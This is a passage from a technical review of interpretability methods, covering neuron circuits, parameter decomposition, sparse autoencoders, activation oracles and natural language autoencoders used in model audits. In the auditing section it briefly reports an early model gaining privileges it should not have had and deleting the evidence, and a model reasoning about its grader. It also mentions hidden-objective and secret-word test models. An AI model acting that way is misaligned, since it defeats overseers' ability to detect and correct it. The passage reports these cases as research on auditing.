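Marks and colleagues needed many more neurons than features to explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace much of this difference to what was counted as a neuron. The usual baseline for an MLP layer is the coordinates of its output, but these don't correspond to individual neurons, because the layer's second matrix has already mixed all the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the values in the middle of the layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. On the same agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

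SAE features still had a small advantage, which disappeared when the researchers also changed the attribution method. Marks and colleagues averaged gradients at ten points for each estimate. The new method, RelP, needs only one gradient calculation. It treats several quantities as constants, fixed at their values on the current prompt: the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function. A neuron's score is then

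score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

Here m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The neuron's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on a prompt whose subject is plural instead of singular, or vice versa.

RelP needs one correction because Llama's MLP layers are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the input. Suppose these numbers are 2 and 3, and the constant part of the nonlinear function is 1, so the neuron's output is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 12, twice the actual output. RelP halves the gradient at this point so that the attribution doesn't double every time a path goes through an MLP layer.

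The researchers used RelP to find a circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 460,000 in the model. The model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb when they set every other neuron to its average value, and lost almost all of it when they set only those 200 to their averages. Circuits of SAE features on MLP outputs did about as well for their size, even though they could include error nodes. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons did almost as well as SAE features.

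These results concern four sentence templates and a choice between two verb forms. A list of neurons also doesn't show how they interact. When Arora and colleagues pruned the links between neurons as well, they needed about 100,000 links to keep just over 80% of the behaviour.

The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment of Lindsey and colleagues on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used RelP to identify 257 neurons and chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those in Anthropic's graph, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the name of a capital. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead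 of its capital.

Two different models and two kinds of unit led to the same six groups, but the researchers already knew Anthropic's groups and left most of the 257 neurons out of their account. Some neurons also don't match their labels well. One of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un", and one of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston.

### Why Anthropic's comparison came out differently

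Ameisen and colleagues had tested neurons against transcoders in 2025 and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero. These thresholded neurons did worse than transcoder features on interpretability and on graph scores, which measure how much of the influence on the output passes through named units rather than error nodes.

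One likely reason for the conflict is that the groups chose their neurons differently. A threshold keeps the most active neurons and treats the rest as error, but Templeton and colleagues found that activity is a poor guide to importance. RelP instead ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the output. Arora and colleagues complain that Anthropic never reported the simplest comparison, which would use the same tracing method but replace the CLT features with neurons.

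The two groups also measured different things. Anthropic's graph scores cover everything that influences the output, whereas the agreement test covers only the difference between two verb forms, so anything that promotes both forms equally cancels out. A small circuit can do very well on the agreement test and badly on the graph scores. Arora and colleagues also ran their numerical comparison against SAEs, not transcoders, and they didn't compare how readable neurons and features are, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's finding on interpretability. It could be that neurons are good enough for finding what drives a narrow behaviour and that transcoder features give a more readable account of a whole output.

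The main objection to neuron circuits is that they are hard to read, and Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping and describing neurons automatically, and have since built a pipeline to do this. They also argue that SAEs rest on unproven assumptions about what features are like, so researchers should first learn as much as they can from neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many late-layer transcoder features closely match single neurons, which gives this argument some support.

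### Splitting the weights into components

A neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, and one computation may involve many neurons or attention heads. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the model's weights into new units, called components, which add up to the original weights. Only a few components are needed for any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition and tested it on three toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called that method impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, they introduced a replacement that could handle slightly larger models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) published the first decomposition of a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a project led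 by the interpretability company Goodfire.

Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The subcomponents plus a remainder term, which training keeps small, sum exactly to the matrix.

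A second network estimates an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each token. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays in full. If g is 0, then m equals r, so training can remove all of the subcomponent, part of it or none. The model's output should stay nearly the same whatever the values of r. The stochastic method chooses them at random. The 2026 version also uses an optimiser that searches for the values that do the most damage, which is why its developers call it adversarial parameter decomposition. Further penalties reduce the number of important subcomponents and split up those that are important too often.

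Training tests many combinations of removals because removing everything unimportant at once can be misleading. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unimportant, but removing either one alone shifts it by 5. A decomposition could also have a separate component for every training text and reproduce each output perfectly without representing anything about how the model works. Its outputs would be wrong once training switched on some of the components meant for other texts.

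### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Training used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, and each token needed 205 on average.

The model's cross-entropy loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents but without the remainder, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When the researchers kept only the important subcomponents, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, which is as bad as cutting the model's training compute to 8–12%. So parameter decomposition avoids reconstruction error only with the full list of subcomponents, and the error returns when someone shortens the list enough to use it as an explanation.

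Transcoders have the same problem. The researchers compared them with parameter decomposition by replacing all four MLP layers at once. At a given level of sparsity, parameter decomposition increased the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, however the researchers counted active units. But they had trained it to reproduce the model's final output, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When the training objectives matched, parameter decomposition no longer had a clear lead, although it did better than the transcoders when tested on an objective it hadn't been trained on.

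The subcomponents were about as readable as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored those with an importance below 0.1. They measured readability by showing a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asking it to find the odd one out.

When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use hardly changed. But transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew, and the researchers confirmed that many of the added features were narrower versions of existing ones. If this holds for larger models, the number of subcomponents in use will depend on the language model, whereas the number of SAE or transcoder features depends heavily on the chosen dictionary size.

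The same method works on attention layers. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one of its main partners in the key matrix is active on "it". Together they make a token such as "is" attend to an earlier "it". They therefore help explain why attention goes where it does, which the original attribution graphs leave out. Most of these subcomponents are spread over several heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of what they do.

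Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs from the subcomponents. Given "The princess lost", the model assigned a probability of 0.586 to "her". With all but six subcomponents removed, the probability rose to 0.895. Some of the six carried information that the princess is female, and the others responded to "lost". But when the optimiser restored the most damaging combination of other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. In the same test, a circuit of 150 subcomponents gave 0.443. The smaller circuit had left out the parts of the model that suppress other continuations. A researcher who tested it only by removing everything else would have thought it a nearly complete explanation.

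Even the larger graph shows only how information flows between subcomponents, not how they combine inside the MLP neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues say their explanations are incomplete for this reason. The method also has trouble separating two computations that are both active on nearly every token, according to a comment on the *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* announcement. This follows from defining components by when the model needs them.

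### Robustness and scale

The decomposition isn't yet faithful to the model by its own standard, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can change the output greatly. A search for damaging combinations found an average divergence from the original output probabilities of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps, where zero means no change.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 unused computations each add a small amount of noise to an output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise cancels, so it seems reasonable to call them all unimportant, but an optimiser can remove the 50 negative ones and leave a total of +5. They suggest requiring robustness only to the changes people will actually make, such as removing the subcomponents a model uses for biology. I find this reasonable, but they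 admit they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they think much more should be achievable.

Size is the more obvious limitation. The *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* announcement calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the decomposed model has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that decomposing large models takes vast amounts of computing. They decompose only the parts that process chosen inputs and put everything else into a single catch-all component. This suits an auditor with a specific question, but not one who wants to discover what mechanisms a model contains.

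*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) demonstrates a decomposition on Qwen-3-8B, which is over 100 times larger. The same weights can be decomposed in many ways, so the method ties each weight component to the activation features that it reads or writes, which helps to choose between decompositions. It also trains each component to reproduce what happens at its own weight matrix, which is easier than working backwards from the final output. However, using learned activation features brings them back into an approach that was supposed to make them unnecessary.

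### Models trained to be readable

All of these methods start from a trained model that nobody designed to be understood. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, instead trains a new model with most of its weights constrained to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This differs from the sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, which limits how many neurons are active at once.

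In an ordinary model with a residual stream of 768 dimensions, each neuron reads 768 numbers and adds something to all 768. A neuron in a weight-sparse model might read two numbers and write to one. If the two happened to represent opening and closing brackets, a person could write out its whole rule:

neuron output = ReLU(2 × opening bracket − 3 × closing bracket)

For each of several simple tasks, the OpenAI researchers pruned the model to the smallest set of units that could still do the task, replacing the others with their average activations. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a comparable pretraining loss. They often contained neurons and residual stream coordinates that corresponded to natural concepts, with few connections between them. Making the weights sparser improved interpretability but reduced capability.

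*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. The zero weights need no explanation, so together with the interpretable ones they make up a large share of all the weights.

A small circuit can still misrepresent how the full model works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results with new code on three language tasks, then gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method finds circuits that the full model doesn't follow. The post warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. The six-subcomponent circuit for "her" shows how this can go wrong, since it was both small and accurate. The OpenAI researchers had also tested removing only a circuit's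 units from the full model, which severely damaged its performance. This shows that the model needs those units, but it could still use them differently when the rest of the network is running normally.

Cost is a more basic objection. In their post on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI researchers say that their models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that nobody is likely to train frontier models directly this way. One of their answers is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that convert activations between the two models. Training rewards good predictions even when text passes through a mixture of sparse and dense layers. In principle, researchers could then find a computation in the sparse model and translate it into the dense one.

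The results so far are preliminary, and using bridges loses much of the original advantage. The sparse model becomes another separately trained imitation and, like a transcoder, may reach the right output by different steps from the model it imitates.

The researchers mainly hope to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size. They argue that understanding even a model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship of 2020, could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. Researchers could learn from such a model what kinds of mechanism to look for elsewhere, but an auditor couldn't use it to explain why a particular commercial model gave a particular answer.

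## The case that simpler tools suffice

Interpretability researchers chose reconstruction error, graph scores and interpretability scores as standards for their own work. Some researchers would rather compare methods with the simplest alternative on practical tasks, such as detecting a harmful request or changing what a model writes about. SAEs have lost most of these comparisons. The best-known comparisons didn't include transcoders, so the main argument against transcoders is their lack of demonstrated uses.

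### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results about SAEs. The team had invested heavily in SAEs, and an earlier update had named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. Because nobody knows a model's true features, it was hard to tell how well SAEs worked. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were ever to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible.

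They chose the task of detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. The baseline was a linear probe, which gives an activation x the score

score = w · x + b

and learns w and b from labelled examples. An SAE-based probe does the same with the strengths of k features in place of x. Smith and colleagues expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe on the whole activation can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples, whereas a few meaningful features should capture what they really have in common.

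The training set had about 4,000 prompts for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers added jailbreaks (passages meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse) to some harmful prompts. They made other prompts harmless by asking only how many words the prompt contained. A second test set used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless versions, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

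The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Around 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

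The SAEs discarded relevant information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe on the full reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activation for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones.

The baseline was so good that the SAEs could at best have tied with it. It's also unclear why they did worse. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues are less sure that a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

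The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the dataset. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. But Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

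Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on many classification tasks. The probes were occasionally the best on a single dataset, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods gave no consistent gain. In a post about their work on SAE probing, the researchers describe being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, which came from taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach doesn't systematically beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

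After these results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority and turned to other topics, such as comparing a model before and after fine-tuning and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues also thought transcoders were unlikely to transform the field soon, although they had tested only SAEs. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring mysterious failures. This explains why the same team released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs, transcoders and CLTs, in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that such research is no longer a priority for the team, which hopes other researchers will find the models useful.

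### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so each had a feature that supposedly represented it.

For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training examples that contained it, and the Gemma model being studied wrote 72 ordinary responses. A full set of examples costs less than a cent. The simplest method computes the difference in means:

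w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The dot product x · w measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding αw to the activation, where α is a chosen strength, makes the model more likely to write about that concept. The SAE method detects the concept with a feature's encoder and steers by adding the feature's decoder direction.

The detection test included difficult negatives, in which a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense. In the steering test, the model responded to ten ordinary instructions per concept. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

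score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. For each concept, the researchers chose α using five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
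| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier using only word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Using the training examples to choose the feature raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many suitable features exist but the labels point to the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels are part of the problem, since the automated pipeline that wrote them tends to describe particular words and miss abstract concepts. However, 0.917 is only slightly better than the 0.914 achieved by counting words, and choosing the feature this way did not improve steering.

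The steering scores count against editing activations in general. Difference in means scored higher than SAEs, but both scored far below prompting, and the linear probe scored below both. A direction that detects a concept well may not work well for making the model write about it.

### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs steer much better when their features have better labels. They took the labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted a tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They then scored the match between feature and tag:

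match = 2TP ÷ (2TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with both the feature's prediction and the tag, FP is the number with only the prediction, and FN is the number with only the tag. The weight c depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. They discarded rare tags and any features with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

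With features from several of the forums, Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting. Skipping the check on a feature's effect on the output made little difference. This surprised the researchers, because a feature that detects a topic doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. When a feature labelled "alcohol" was switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. When one labelled "China" was switched on, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored zero because it ignored the instruction.

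The reply makes a good case that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but its comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues sampled their features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best-matching ones. They also took the LoRA scores from AxBench without repeating the fine-tuning on the new labels. Prompting improved with these simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

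A more basic difficulty is that the new labels come from tagged data. Anyone with such data could also compute a difference in means from it, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test this.

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues find similar gaps throughout the literature. On one benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, difference in means scored 84.5 when computed on the activations and 42.3 when computed on SAE features. But the two versions acted at different layers, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from using SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about SAEs to differences in tasks, baselines, labels and ways of choosing features. To isolate the dictionary's contribution, they propose giving SAEs and competing methods the same labels, selection rules and tuning effort. Until researchers do this,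 the evidence supports the survey's advice to try simpler methods first for a known concept, but not the claim that SAE features are inherently worse.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

All of these tasks start with a concept someone has already named. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse at such tasks, but argues that their strength is in finding concepts nobody has specified. A hospital might want to know which unsuspected details in patients' notes predict their health, or a company might want to know what is biasing its model. Neither can train a probe, because they don't know what to label.

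This is a fair reply to AxBench, which doesn't test discovery, but it's less convincing as a reply to Kantamneni and colleagues, whose simple methods also found unexpected flaws in datasets.

Better evidence comes from audits of models with planted objectives. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. Three teams found it, and SAE features were among the tools that helped. But the teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how much the SAEs added. Anthropic's later use of SAE features to audit its own Claude models has the same limitation, and in those audits nobody knows in advance what should be found.

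### Models that answer questions about activations

A list of features may not be the best way to learn something unexpected from a language model's activations. Another option is to train a second language model to describe the activations in words.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. The training tasks included answering questions about activations, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text around an activation. The researchers then tested the oracles on problems quite different from these tasks. In one, a model had learned to help a user guess the secret word "tree" without ever saying it, and an oracle given its activations identified both the game and the word.

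Predictive concept decoders keep part of the older approach. They compress an activation into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder then answers questions using only that list.

An answer in fluent English may still be wrong, and an ordinary activation comes with no correct description to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use reconstruction as a substitute. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser, V, receives an activation h in the place where a word's embedding would normally go and writes a description. The reconstructor, R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training aims to make this error small:

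error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

An NLA therefore resembles an SAE, but its intermediate code is English text instead of a list of feature strengths. Because text consists of discrete words, gradients can't pass back through it to the verbaliser, so training uses reinforcement learning: the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to a smaller error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that this process was unstable when both parts started as plain copies of the model, so the developers first trained them on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

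### How far to trust the descriptions

A low error shows that a description carries information about the activation, but not that it explains the activation well. The verbaliser could copy the text that the model was reading, and the reconstructor could recover the activation from that. A description can also identify an activation without explaining much about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a related method in which descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

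Researchers call the copying problem text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that it also makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle could reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. Models with a secret trained into their weights can be used to test for it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares versions of the same model that conceal different words (moon, ship or snow). Given identical text, the descriptions named a different word for each version, which copying the text can't explain. Across twelve such models, the descriptions named the secret at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the verbalisers had been trained only on the original models.

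Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the version with the secret and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models tested. These tests show that the descriptions can contain information that isn't in the text, but a single word is a much simpler secret than a plan or a motive.

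Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that NLAs revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Such descriptions give auditors useful leads, but they often include false claims, so auditors have to confirm them with other evidence.

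Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on problems with known answers, using Qwen3-8B. All their measures improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written. Longer training apparently replaced details that would help an auditor with details that help the reconstructor. They reduced false claims by having another language model check the claims during a short final stage of training. When they used this check from the start of training, the descriptions became vague.

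Another experiment tested whether NLAs could reveal information that Qwen3-8B seemed to encode but couldn't report, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate when given NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions. An auditor with access to a stronger model therefore has little need for the activations when answering this kind of question.

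NLAs have so far been least helpful for questions about cause. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model chose wrongly, they used the NLA to judge whether the mark had misled it, then checked by removing the mark and running the question again. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method made these judgements more accurate. They cite a separate 2026 study in which several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than a method that used only the transcript at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect a model's behaviour. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

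## How much of the model's output each method reproduces

Published figures on how well features reproduce a model's output vary widely. In 2024 Gao and colleagues found that using an SAE's reconstruction worsened GPT-4's predictions as much as cutting its training compute to a tenth would. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model that chose the same top token as the original on about half of their test prompts. In 2026 *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reported 98.7% agreement for a small Qwen3 model. These figures don't show a trend, because the researchers replaced different parts of the models and tested them on very different text.

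### One layer or every layer

An SAE test usually changes the model in one place. The layers before the SAE run normally, so the SAE receives a real activation. The layers after it also run normally, but on the SAE's slightly inaccurate reconstruction of that activation. In a replacement model, transcoders replace every MLP layer, so their errors compound.

Suppose a model has 17 MLP layers, and replacing any one of them with its transcoder changes the top token on 4% of prompts. If these changes were independent and never cancelled, the full replacement model would keep the original top token on 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%, of prompts. Real errors aren't independent, but a 50% match across the whole model can occur even when each layer's transcoder is fairly good.

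The task is harder in one respect for an SAE on the residual stream, because it has to reproduce everything the model has computed so far about a token. A replacement model keeps the original embeddings and attention layers, so it only has to reproduce the MLPs' outputs.

Reconstruction errors are just as hard to compare, because the CLT figures are for MLP outputs and the SAE figures are for the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest CLT for the 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and an error of 11.5%. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The active features are counted across all layers, so the research model's CLT uses only about five per token for each MLP layer. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues used up to 300 features per token at a single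 layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

The CLT errors are also averages over layers, which can hide large differences between layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* gives the error layer by layer for CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers. With ten active features in every layer, the error was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. The average was 27.6%, which greatly understates the error for anyone tracing a step in the middle of the model. Letting the CLT use more of its features in the difficult layers reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

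The test procedure can also change the result. The same researchers left out tokens with extremely large activations, almost all of them the first token of a text. One of their CLTs had an error of 26.98% when it selected features across a whole batch of tokens, as it did during training, and 29.04% when it selected them separately for each token, as it would in use. That gap is larger than most of the differences between the TopK designs they compared.

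### Loss measured in training compute

Gao and colleagues obtained the GPT-4 result by running the model with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature SAE in place of one layer's activation. They then asked how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. This works because loss falls smoothly as compute rises, so each loss corresponds to a particular amount of compute.

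Suppose a model's loss follows the curve

loss = 2 × c^(−0.05)

where c is the share of its full training compute. The fully trained model has a loss of 2.00. If an SAE raises this to 2.24, the matching share is (2.24 ÷ 2)^(−20), or about 10%. An increase to 2.07 would already correspond to losing half the compute. The later part of training costs a great deal and improves the loss only slightly, so a modest loss increase becomes a large loss of compute.

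Expressing a loss increase as an equivalent reduction in training compute makes it easier to judge how serious it is, but GPT-4 with an SAE doesn't necessarily behave like a model trained on a tenth of the compute. The SAE could mainly worsen predictions of rare names or technical terms, for example, while the model trained with less compute might be slightly worse at everything.

It also can't make different interventions comparable. Bushnaq and colleagues reported nearly the same figure, 8–12%, after reducing every weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model to its important subcomponents, while Gao and colleagues changed one activation in GPT-4, a far larger model. The GPT-4 figure is also from 2024, so it is a poor guide to what the best current SAEs would achieve.

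### Matching the top token

Ameisen and colleagues' 50% figure comes from their largest CLT for the 18-layer model. They call this a hard evaluation because, without error terms, a single mistake can severely degrade the result. Larger CLTs matched the model's output more often than smaller ones, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

The researchers sampled prompts from ordinary text but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removed tokens that almost any imitation would get right, such as the second half of a common phrase. The match would probably be higher on unfiltered text.

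Counting how often the top token matches is also a coarse measure. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny error can swap their order and count as a failure. A fall in the top token's probability from 0.79 to 0.30 counts as a success if that token is still the most likely, even though the fall would increase the loss much more than the swap.

### Why one replacement model agreed 98.7% of the time

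*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* studies how Qwen3 models store facts about a user and retrieve them later. It uses 50 prompts for each of three operations: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from stored facts. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%) for the models with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, and on 146 (97.3%) for each of the two sizes in between.

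The prompts were much easier than Anthropic's. They were 45 to 65 tokens long, and each ended with the start of a structured answer, which left the model little freedom in what came next. To decide what to do with a stored fact, for example, the model only had to choose between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing.

Whether the replacement model included error terms matters even more. The researchers traced circuits with a local replacement model, which includes them, but when describing the agreement test they don't say whether they used it there too. If they did, agreement would be 100% by construction, apart from rounding errors. The experiments used a low-precision number format, so rounding could plausibly account for two to four mismatches.

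A second measure, the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, makes this explanation more likely. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical, and it averaged 0.0004 for the smallest model. This means the average shift in any one token's probability can't exceed about 1.4 percentage points. It would be surprising if uncorrected transcoders in all 28 layers came this close when Anthropic's CLT matched only half the time, even allowing for the easier prompts.

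The researchers found no working circuit for extracting or retrieving facts in the smallest model. They cite the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason, but it can't do so if the test included error terms.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Because the local replacement model always reproduces the original model's output, Ameisen and colleagues judge it by two graph scores, which range from 0 to 1 and compare the influence of features with that of error nodes.

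The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that can be followed all the way back to the tokens of the prompt without meeting an error node. The completeness score looks at each node separately:

completeness = Σ_n w_n c_n ÷ Σ_n w_n

Here c_n is the share of node n's input that doesn't come from error nodes, and w_n is the node's total influence on the output. The output node has a weight of 1 if the graph explains a single token.

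Suppose an output takes 0.8 of its input from feature F and 0.2 from an error node. F takes half its input from the prompt and half from another error node. Only one path leads from the prompt to the output, so

replacement = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.8:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

Completeness is higher because it counts partial explanations. The graph explains most of the output's immediate input, even though half of what activated F is unknown.

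The two scores also respond differently to longer chains. Suppose F takes half its input from a second feature, G, instead of directly from the prompt, and G takes half its input from the prompt and half from an error node. The replacement score halves to 0.20, because the signal has to survive another step. Completeness hardly changes:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.64

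### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

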